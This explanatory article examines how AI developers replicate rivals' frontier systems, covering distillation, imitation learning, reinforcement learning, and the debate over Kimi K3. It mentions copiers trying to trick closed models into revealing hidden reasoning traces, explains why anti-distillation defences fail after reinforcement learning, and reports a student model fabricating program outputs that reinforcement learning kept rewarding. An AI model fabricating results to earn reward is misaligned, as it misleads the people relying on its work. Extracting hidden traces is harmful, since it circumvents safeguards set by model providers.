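# Whether AI developers should replicate competitors' frontier systems, and the risks of imitation

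## What does it mean to replicate a rival's AI system?

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Only a few companies build them, and when one releases something clearly stronger, each of the others has to decide whether to reproduce it. Replication means reproducing what a rival's system can do, by any method. Imitation is the narrower case of replication based on the rival's outputs, design or published methods. A developer that reaches the same ability through its own research has replicated the rival's system without imitating it. People often call both "copying", which is confusing because an imitator may not understand what it has built, while a developer that did its own research usually does.

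### From base model to product

What there is to copy depends on how developers make these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples, mostly from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. The training procedure slightly adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake (in a language model, typically a wrong guess at the next piece of text). Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but which developers have not yet adapted to particular tasks.

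Post-training shapes the model in two ways. Developers show it good answers and train it to produce similar ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning can improve performance greatly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to one of its base models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1-Zero's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, level with a version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models such as these write a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before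 they answer.

Last, developers build a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. This stage also includes software that lets a model plan, use tools and act in several steps.

The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that earlier improvements came mostly from larger pre-training runs, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer in use. This shift helps a copier, who can skip the most expensive stage by downloading one of the base models that several companies publish. But companies keep details of their post-training secret. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert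 notes that frontier companies still treat their data on human preferences as a competitive moat.

### Capability, design, product

A developer replicating a rival's AI system may be trying to copy its capabilities, its design, or the product. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as solving competition problems or finding bugs in software. The design is how its makers built it, including the architecture, the training data, and the reinforcement-learning recipe. The product is what users see and pay for.

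A company can easily reproduce one of these without the others. It can match a rival's score in mathematics using a method the rival never used. It can follow a published design closely and still get a weaker model, because its base model is worse or the publication left something out. It can also sell a nearly identical product while renting the model inside it. A claim that someone has "replicated" a system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these they reproduced and what the evidence is. The evidence is usually a benchmark score, which relates only to capability, and only to the part of it that the benchmark covers.

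### The routes

The most respectable route is independent research towards the same capability. Nobody forbids it, and a developer that succeeds owns its method and can improve on it. But the developer lacks the rival's head start and may also lack the money, since this research takes a lot of computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Even an independent developer, though, learns from the rival that the capability is achievable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one company's breakthrough, others put more effort into a goal they now know they can reach. Several developers followed o1 with reasoning models of their own within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training.

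A developer can also re-implement a rival's published methods, which the law normally permits, subject to patents and software licences. This gives the developer the system's design, or as much of it as the rival published. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

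*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how much a published description can leave out. DeepSeek had described its reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and reported 47 points on AIME 2024 after applying it to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. The DAPO team ran the basic published algorithm on the same base model and got 30. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times (sixteen, in DAPO's runs), marks each answer right or wrong, and reinforces the answers that beat their group's average. If all sixteen answers are right, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened with more and more questions as training went on. After other changes had raised the score to 42, dropping the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong raised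 it to 50, the largest gain from any single change.

Another problem was the limit on how far one update may change the model. With the usual setting, a word fragment with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while one already at 90% was effectively unrestricted, so the model stopped exploring and its answers to a question became nearly identical. Loosening the upper limit added two points to the score. After five fixes in all, the score reached 50, in half the training steps DeepSeek had needed. The DAPO team suspects that DeepSeek's paper omitted critical details. A less skilled team following the same paper would presumably have stayed near 30, and might have blamed the method.

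Even then, the DAPO team had matched DeepSeek's recipe but not its best system. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists a score of 71.0 for the same kind of training on DeepSeek's own base model and 79.8 for the finished R1.

A third route is to build on open weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, so the copier receives the result of somebody else's pre-training, and often of their post-training too. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its model Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model's licence permits this, subject to its terms. The weights do not come with the training data or the full recipe, so the copier can modify the model but may not know how to make its successor. If a rival keeps its strongest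 model closed, a copier taking this route must build on a third company's work instead.

Hiring a rival's staff brings in knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, which settings matter, and what a training run looks like when it is about to go wrong. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from documents. Companies may normally hire whom they like, subject to employment contracts, but if a new employee brings confidential files or discloses trade secrets, both the employee and the new employer risk a lawsuit. The new employee also arrives without the old employer's chips and data. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew at once how to reproduce a new model would still have to train it. In its example, training takes three months, during which the leader continues to advance. Researchers also move in the other direction,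 leaving small laboratories for rich ones.

The fifth route, training on the rival's outputs, is the one behind most of the current quarrels. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form the copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to give the same answers to the same prompts. (There is an older technical sense, in which the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Outsiders rarely get to see those, and when people say that one company distils from another they mean the simpler thing.)

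Training on a rival system's outputs gives the copier a capability without the design behind it, sometimes at a much lower cost. On one mathematics competition, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 points after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and 50 after DAPO's, but 72.6 when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead, according to figures that Epoch AI reproduces. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* records that another team then added reinforcement learning to the resulting model and reached 79.7, practically R1's own score. The approaches are easy to combine. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, which set out to rebuild R1's whole training process in public, begins by training on R1's own reasoning, as *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes. However, all these scores come from the same competition, and a model that matches R1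 there may trail it badly elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher model, but that it can spread advanced capabilities faster, even from closed models. Reasoning models are harder to distil because closed providers have stopped returning the reasoning traces that copiers want. Lambert says that distillers have responded by turning to open models, or by trying to trick closed ones into revealing the hidden traces. An open-weight model's licence determines whether distilling from it is permitted. Providers of closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Distillation that breaches such a ban is called unauthorised, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it.

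Stealing a rival's model weights is a crime almost everywhere, and it yields more at once than any other route. The thief gets the model itself, with all its capabilities, and needs only enough chips to run it. But the thief still lacks the training data, the training recipe, the people and any surrounding software that stayed on the rival's servers. The stolen model also stays fixed at the version taken, so it quickly becomes outdated.

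### A copy in a day

In February 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code, copied OpenAI's deep research in about 24 hours, a deadline it had set itself. The case shows how much a product can differ from the model behind it. Deep research, which OpenAI had launched on 2 February, is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the feature ran on a version of o3, then unreleased, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI disclosed little about the agent framework, the software that lets the model use tools and organise its work in steps.

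OpenAI and Hugging Face both tested their systems on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. One asks which fruits in a certain 2008 painting also appeared on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner, which must be identified from its later use as a film prop. OpenAI reported 67.36% for deep research, counting one attempt per question. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reported 55.15% for the copy on the validation set. The best earlier open framework, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had scored about 46%, and the team borrowed its simple text-only browser and file reader. Most of the improvement came from having the agent write its actions as short pieces of computer code. When the team made it use a more conventional format, the score fell to 33%.

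Twenty-two points therefore depended on a decision about the software around the model, which a good team could make in a day. But Hugging Face did not reproduce the model itself, and its copy of OpenAI's product ran on an older OpenAI model. A member of the team wrote in a post on Hugging Face's site that the copy was "powered by o1", and it reached OpenAI's models through the interface that OpenAI sells to developers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*. If OpenAI had cut off access, the team would have needed another model, though it had designed the framework so that others could swap in open models.

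The scores are not enough to attribute the remaining twelve points to o3. OpenAI's system also had a better browser, which Hugging Face named as a probable reason for the gap, and OpenAI's announcement lists an earlier system at 63.64%, so a high score on GAIA did not depend on the new model. The copy was also unfinished. Some people who tried the public demonstration reported long queues that ended in an error, because the agent had gathered more text than the model could take in. To go further, a copier would need to train a model for the job, as Alibaba later did with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model that McConnon describes in *Deep research on a dime*.

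### Good for whom?

Whether a developer should replicate a rival's system involves two questions. The first is whether the benefits to the developer outweigh the drawbacks, including dependence on the rival, legal trouble and the research it did not do while copying. The second is how the copy affects everybody else, including people who never use it but have to live with what it makes possible.

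Copying a rival's system can affect the company and the public differently. Hugging Face gave its agent away, so outsiders got a free tool, while the company got publicity and perhaps a few job applicants, since its announcement ends with a vacancy for an engineer. In other cases, a company may profit from a cheap copy of a powerful model while the public bears the risk. This is especially so if the company releases the weights, because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent dangerous use).

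Replicating a capability also does not automatically replicate its safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company tested the system for safety before launch. Hugging Face's announcement mentions no such tests, though its system still used an OpenAI model with OpenAI's safety training. A developer that used its own model would have to do that safety work itself or release the system without it.

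## What does a model learn from a rival's answers, and what does it miss?

A developer that trains a model on a rival's outputs has only text to work with. The model can learn a great deal from that text, but how much depends on what the text contains, how capable the model already is, and what the developer does with the model afterwards.

### Probabilities and text

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating the process with the lengthened text. In the original sense of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described this as a way to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one cheap enough to serve many users. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers hold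 useful information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a good image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it still gives that mistake a much higher probability than mistaking the BMW for a carrot.

Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's:

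$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q(k)\,\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

The sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary, and training computes it at every position in the text. The divergence is zero only if the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token. It becomes large when the student assigns almost no probability to a token that the teacher makes likely.

A confident teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are often so small that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A network first computes a raw score z for each possible answer, and they divide the scores by a "temperature" τ before turning them into probabilities:

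$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The teacher might give a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At the normal temperature of 1, a student would learn almost nothing from either number. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets half as much weight as the 2, and the 7 gets a little over a third as much, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

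Hinton and colleagues improved a small network's recognition of handwritten digits by training it to match a larger network's softened probabilities. The small network made 146 errors on the test set when trained in the normal way, and 74 when also trained on those probabilities, close to the larger network's 67. They then repeated the exercise without showing the small network any 3s. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to other digits.

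The other kind of distillation uses only the text that the teacher wrote. For a prompt s and an answer u made of tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, training reduces

$$L=-\sum_j \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j})$$

In words, training raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers use the same formula, which is closely related to the KL formula, to train models on human writing. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the text pushes the student in the same direction as matching the full probabilities would, when averaged over many sampled answers. The text is a noisy sample of the same information, and it can be a very poor one. A copier who could collect only the teacher's labels for that handwritten 2 would need about a million of them to see "3" once.

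An ordinary commercial interface allows only this second kind, because it returns text without the probabilities. Some providers used to return the probabilities too, but Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that many have since restricted them because of the risk of copying. Lambert points out that even with the probabilities, a copier can match them token by token only if the teacher and the student divide text into the same tokens. Models from the same developer often do, but models from rival developers often don't. If the teacher's weights are open, the copier can at least compute all the probabilities itself.

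### The ChatGPT imitators of 2023

Several groups made early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training small open models on its answers, and the results looked impressive. Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training base models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They didn't need to query ChatGPT for the broad version of the data, because users had already posted tens of thousands of conversations online.

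About 70 paid raters then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators scored no higher than the base models they started from, and sometimes lower. More imitation data did not help, whereas a larger base model did.

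The raters responded to style. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Only a rater who knew the subject would have noticed. The researchers also removed programming questions from the comparison because their raters could not check the answers reliably.

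Narrow copying worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions with answers in the style of one of the tests, and a student trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The student learned what the text covered, but the text could not supply the general knowledge that ChatGPT had absorbed in pre-training, which involved roughly a thousand times more data. The team concluded that a broad copy would need either an enormous and varied collection of outputs or a better base model, and advised open developers to work on the base model.

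These results do not prove that distillation cannot transfer ability. They are three years old, and the student models were weak even for their time.

### Longer answers and better students

Since then, the training text has come to include more of the reasoning. Most of ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a conclusion and a short explanation. From a reasoning trace, the student can also learn how to reach the answer. By Lambert's figures, Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning set, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The newer set has 23 times as many prompts and more than 40 times as much text per prompt, up from some 190 tokens to more than 8,000.

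Student models have also improved. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that scored 72.6 on a mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, is more than twice the size of the largest model Gudibande and colleagues used. Alibaba also released it later, with better pre-training. Gudibande and colleagues' advice to improve the base model has therefore held up rather well, though their title now sounds too pessimistic.

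In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured what a small student model can still get from commercial models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open base model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters, on traces from three commercial models. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
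|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces accounted for nearly all of the student's improvement on the school problems. Its scores on the competition problems were one to five points higher with traces than with bare answers alone, but still poor. A three-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn from the harder traces.

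The jump from under 1% to over 50% is also less impressive than it looks. Javaheri and colleagues started from the same base model, which scored a similar 0.8% on GSM8K, and raised its score to 40.7% using reinforcement learning without a teacher. The base model must already have had much of the ability, or been able to learn it easily, and almost any sensible training would have brought it out.

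### Mistakes the teacher never made

Training on a rival's answers works least well for long tasks. Suppose a student model learns to repair software from records of a stronger model doing the same. The stronger model rarely deletes the wrong file, so the records rarely show how to recover from that mistake. When the student makes it, the student faces a situation its training did not cover and is more likely to make another mistake. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says the main problem with learning purely from an expert's behaviour is that the learner cannot learn to recover from failures.

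Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied learners that copied an expert at a racing game and at Mario Bros., and proved that errors can compound with the square of the length of the task. Lecture slides from the University of Washington write the bound as

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected cost of a whole task, which we can take to be the number of steps that go wrong. The expert is π*, the student is π̂, and T is the number of steps. The student's error rate per step in the situations the expert encounters is ε.

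Over T steps, the chance that the student departs from the expert's path is at most Tε. If it departs and never returns, it may get up to T steps wrong. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of T²ε on the expected number of wrong steps.

Suppose the student errs once in 10,000 steps (ε = 0.0001) and the task takes 100 steps. The chance of departing from the path is then 0.01, and a departure causes at most 100 mistakes, so the bound is one expected mistake per task. In practice that would mean 99 clean runs and one that goes wrong from beginning to end. If the student could always recover, each error would count only once, and the expected number of mistakes would be 0.01. If the task were ten times longer, at 1,000 steps, the bound would rise a hundredfold to 100 expected mistakes, while the figure for a student that could always recover would rise tenfold to 0.1.

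This is an upper limit, and a real student will often do better because many mistakes are easy to undo. Lambert considers the result more of an analogy when applied to language models, since their training compares probabilities instead of counting each token as right or wrong. Reasoning traces may also help, because the student sees at least one recovery if the teacher tries something, notices that it fails and backs out. But that shows the student how to recover from the kind of mistake the teacher makes, and a weaker model makes other kinds too.

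One remedy from imitation learning research is to let the student act and have the expert supply the right action in each situation the student reaches. According to Lambert, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence rather than its square. In the version for language models, called on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have each used this to combine several of their own specialist models into one. But the scores come from the teacher's probabilities, so a developer cannot use this method with a rival's model that returns only text.

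### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning also trains the student in the situations it gets itself into, and it does not need a teacher. In its basic form, each training step adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\,r(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)\,\right]$$

The student, whose probabilities are p, writes an attempt x. A checker sets r to 1 if x is right and 0 if it is wrong. The remaining term is the change in the weights that would make x more likely. Averaged over many attempts, the update makes the student more likely to write what worked.

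The formula also shows why the attempts must be the student's own. If the developer used a teacher's correct solutions instead, r would always be 1, and the formula would reduce to the one for imitating the teacher's text. The student would again learn about the teacher's situations and get no information about which of its own habits lead to wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning works poorly unless the student already succeeds some of the time. If the student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and makes sixteen attempts, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one is right, so most of the computing power is wasted. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. Training on a teacher's worked solutions can raise the student's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

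Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from each of their student models. They found that distillation did more to increase the number of questions a student could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on a single attempt. In their explanation, imitation penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability across many answers, including some wrong ones. Under reinforcement learning, the student can leave out most of the possible solutions as long as it has one that works, so it concentrates on a few.

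They then compared the methods on students from three model families, averaging each score over three sets of mathematics problems. The smallest student had a smaller teacher than the others, which all learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Student | Base model | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
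|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |

Combining the teacher's text with reinforcement learning worked best in every case, but the benefit varied a lot. For the three Qwen students, adding the teacher's text improved scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, which may be due to chance. For Gemma and Llama, it added six to seven points. The Qwen students probably gained less because their base models were already good enough at mathematics for reinforcement learning to get started without help.

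In one case distillation alone beat reinforcement learning, by 84.7% to 79.3%, and the reason is instructive. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a habit of writing a computer program to solve a problem and then making up the program's output. This was often right, so reinforcement learning rewarded it and the habit stayed. The teacher's solutions contained no programs, and imitating them removed it. Here the teacher's text corrected a fault that the student's own successes would have preserved. (The reverse also happens: a student can take over faults from its teacher, including some that the text doesn't visibly contain.)

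All these students are tiny compared with frontier systems, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They expect similar results for larger models and for programming agents. The published recipes of several larger models do use distillation before reinforcement learning, but Javaheri and colleagues have not shown that the gain is as large for larger models or programming agents.

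### Why defences leak

Reinforcement learning after distillation also undermines providers' defences. Closed providers now commonly return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Researchers have proposed altering answers slightly so that they stay useful to customers but teach a student model less. Tests of such defences have usually stopped when distillation ends, before any reinforcement learning, and the defences can look effective at that stage.

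Javaheri and colleagues trained student models using summaries from commercial models. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students that had learned from full traces. The teacher's text only has to get the student started, so a poor version of it may be enough. Light and moderate alteration of the teacher's answers also failed to do lasting damage to the students. Heavy alteration succeeded, but only because it made the answers too poor for any provider to sell.

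Allouah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, one leading defence cut a student's score from about 57% to 34% when the student learned from every answer. A more selective student still scored 52% against the same defence. The defence also nearly tripled the time the teacher needed to write its answers. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who calls a defence effective should say what sort of copier it is effective against, since a company or a regulator may otherwise rely on protection that a determined rival can get around.

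It is hard to make an answer less useful to a copier without making it less useful to everyone else. A mathematician and a copier who ask for the same proof need the same steps, so removing the steps harms both. Providers can refuse a whole subject when they think the danger justifies it. Anthropic, for example, blocks questions on cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the block frustrated a rival who wanted such material for training. The researchers think that looking for suspicious patterns across many requests is more promising than altering single answers. So far, though, providers seem to have discovered most copying only afterwards.

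### The strongest model may be a poor teacher

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their data and methods in full, have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

The figures in *The Distillation Game* also support this, since a small, free model taught roughly as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into a Qwen model. Their Llama student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH after learning from it. With the three commercial teachers, the same student reached 52% to 55% on GSM8K and 12% to 16% on MATH. The order of the commercial teachers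 changed with the test. GPT-5.4 mini was best for the school problems in GSM8K, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best for the harder ones in MATH. None of the three was its maker's strongest model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well flagships teach.

Nobody seems to have a full explanation. An open teacher model's entire reasoning is visible, which must help. A small student model may also learn more easily from a weaker teacher's plainer steps than from a stronger teacher's shortcuts. Lambert suggests that developers can modify and experiment with open models more easily, and that this alone may make them better to distil from.

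If Lambert is right, a developer that goes to great lengths to obtain answers from a rival's flagship model may be paying for worse data than it could have obtained legally for almost nothing. The exception is a subject in which only the flagship succeeds. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A weaker teacher model produces few correct solutions there, and a student model that has none to learn from may never begin to improve.

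### How much of the result comes from the teacher?

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems, and people immediately disagreed about how much of its ability came from those systems. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation gives Chinese developers a big advantage, though it does not explain all of their success. He thinks the advantage has grown as reinforcement learning has become more important. A developer normally has to build the problems, simulated workplaces and checks its model practises on, which is expensive. In Thompson's account, Chinese developers avoid much of this expense by using frontier models as teachers.

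Lambert disagreed, saying that a rival's outputs come in earlier, when the developer trains the model on perhaps a million prompts with good answers to give it a first grasp of how to reason. This would explain why some Chinese models claim to be Claude, since the name appears in text they learned from. A long process follows in which the developer generates and filters more data and runs a great deal of reinforcement learning. As developers have expanded this later work, the teacher's text has contributed a smaller share of the final performance, and he expects that share to keep falling.

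The disagreement is partly about what a closed model could do during reinforcement learning. It cannot score a student's answer token by token, because its probabilities are hidden, but it could grade whole answers and write problems and tests. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using Claude in this way. Lambert accepts that some of this happened, but says that the number of examples was very small, that grading by a model gives messy results, and that nobody could afford to use a model as expensive as Fable for it on a large scale. Those objections apply mainly to grading. The developer pays only once to have a problem and its test written, and the student can then practise on it thousands of times, so Thompson may have a better case there than Lambert allows.

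Both sides have a stake in this question. Anthropic and OpenAI want governments and courts to treat distillation as serious, and they would like customers to think of Chinese models as copies. Lambert has built open models and has defended them against the charge that they are merely laundered versions of closed ones. In *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he concludes that distillation from American models contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He also thinks Fable appeared too late in K3's development for K3 to have been trained on its answers. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* takes a position in between. It argues that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but explains far from all of its ability, and that K3's estimated score on a broad index of capabilities is about where the trend in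 Chinese models would have put it anyway. The two accounts contradict each other about Fable, and outsiders do not know enough about Moonshot's training to tell which is right.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "share", which is ambiguous when two kinds of training overlap. In the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, the Llama student went from 2.2% to 30.5%, a gain of 28.3 points. Distillation came first and took it to 19.8%, so one could credit the teacher with 17.6 points, or 62% of the gain. But reinforcement learning alone would have taken it to 24.3%, so one could instead credit the teacher with only the last 6.2 points, or 22%. Both calculations are correct. A developer deciding whether to copy should use the second, because it measures what the developer would lose by not copying. For the Qwen students, the loss would have been about a point or less.

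A frontier developer that doesn't train on a rival's outputs probably loses little where its own model already has some success, but may lose a lot in a new subject where it has none. Even then, a rival's outputs are seldom the only way to begin. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, and a developer with money can pay human experts to write solutions. These routes take longer or cost more. Thinking Machines, an American company that released an open-weight model in July, preferred to get its start from Chinese models, according to Stratechery.

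Even a small gain from distillation can decide which model is ahead. Thompson quotes two writers, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who concede that distillation may account for only a small part of a Chinese model's capability, but argue that it accounts for a larger part of the model's lead over American open models, whose makers obey the providers' terms. Competitors with similar base models and reinforcement learning may finish within a few points of each other, and then even the six points that the Llama student gained from its teacher would be enough to change their order.

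## How much does copying speed up a lagging developer, and what happens when access ends?

A lagging developer copies mainly to save time, so it makes sense to measure the benefit in months. That requires knowing when the developer would have reached the same ability without the rival's help, which nobody has established for today's frontier systems. The best evidence on timing comes from an older system, GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020.

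### Two years to copy GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer had trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after GPT-3, was the first deliberate attempt at replication that succeeded. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

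DeepMind was much faster, though it was not trying to make a copy. Seven months after OpenAI's announcement, it had trained Gopher, which Cottier considers better than GPT-3. Google took about 18 months to overtake GPT-3 with PaLM. Both labs already had enough engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they could have moved faster, but they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. DeepMind was closer to realising this than Google, which helped it move first.

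Of everything OpenAI gave away, the news that its approach had worked helped the strongest competitors most. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities above everything else that sped up other developers, including donated computing power and free software for large training runs. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to develop a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it (the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing). His 90% interval runs from one month to 18, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

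Lack of money was the biggest obstacle for weaker developers, followed by lack of expertise. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data cost little compared with computing and most of the ideas became public. Cottier's estimates for the original and the copy follow, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
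| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The copy cost about an eighth as much as the original, but much of that saving had nothing to do with copying. Meta used newer Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and free software had made large training runs easier for everybody. Meta may also have saved less trial and error than one would expect of a company following a known design. The final run accounts for about a quarter of the estimated computing bill in both projects, 24% for GPT-3 and 28% for OPT-175B. (The intervals are wide, so the true shares could be quite different.)

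Meta's project lasted only 78 days, so most of the 23 months had presumably passed before it began. A company of Meta's size could have paid the 2020 price. Part of the lag was therefore the time it took for a company with enough money to decide that an exact copy was worth having, rather than technical difficulty.

### What money can and cannot replace

Cottier also modelled how far a bigger budget can make up for a less skilled team:

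$$B=\frac{K\,Q\,c\,D}{U}$$

B is the total computing budget. Q is the number of calculations in the final training run, and c is the list price of renting a chip for one calculation at its full theoretical speed. D is the fraction of the list price the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the theoretical speed it achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by the computing for the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failed attempt.

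For GPT-3 at 2022 cloud prices, Q times c comes to about $0.82 million. An expert team would need about $1 million if it ran its chips at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5), spent only as much on experiments as on the final run (K = 2), and owned its hardware, which Cottier treats as a 70% discount (D = 0.3). A less experienced team would need about $8.6 million for the same model if it reached 30% of the theoretical speed, used five times the final run's computing in all, and rented its chips at a 37% discount. Cottier thinks four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have reproduced GPT-3 on a budget of around $10 million.

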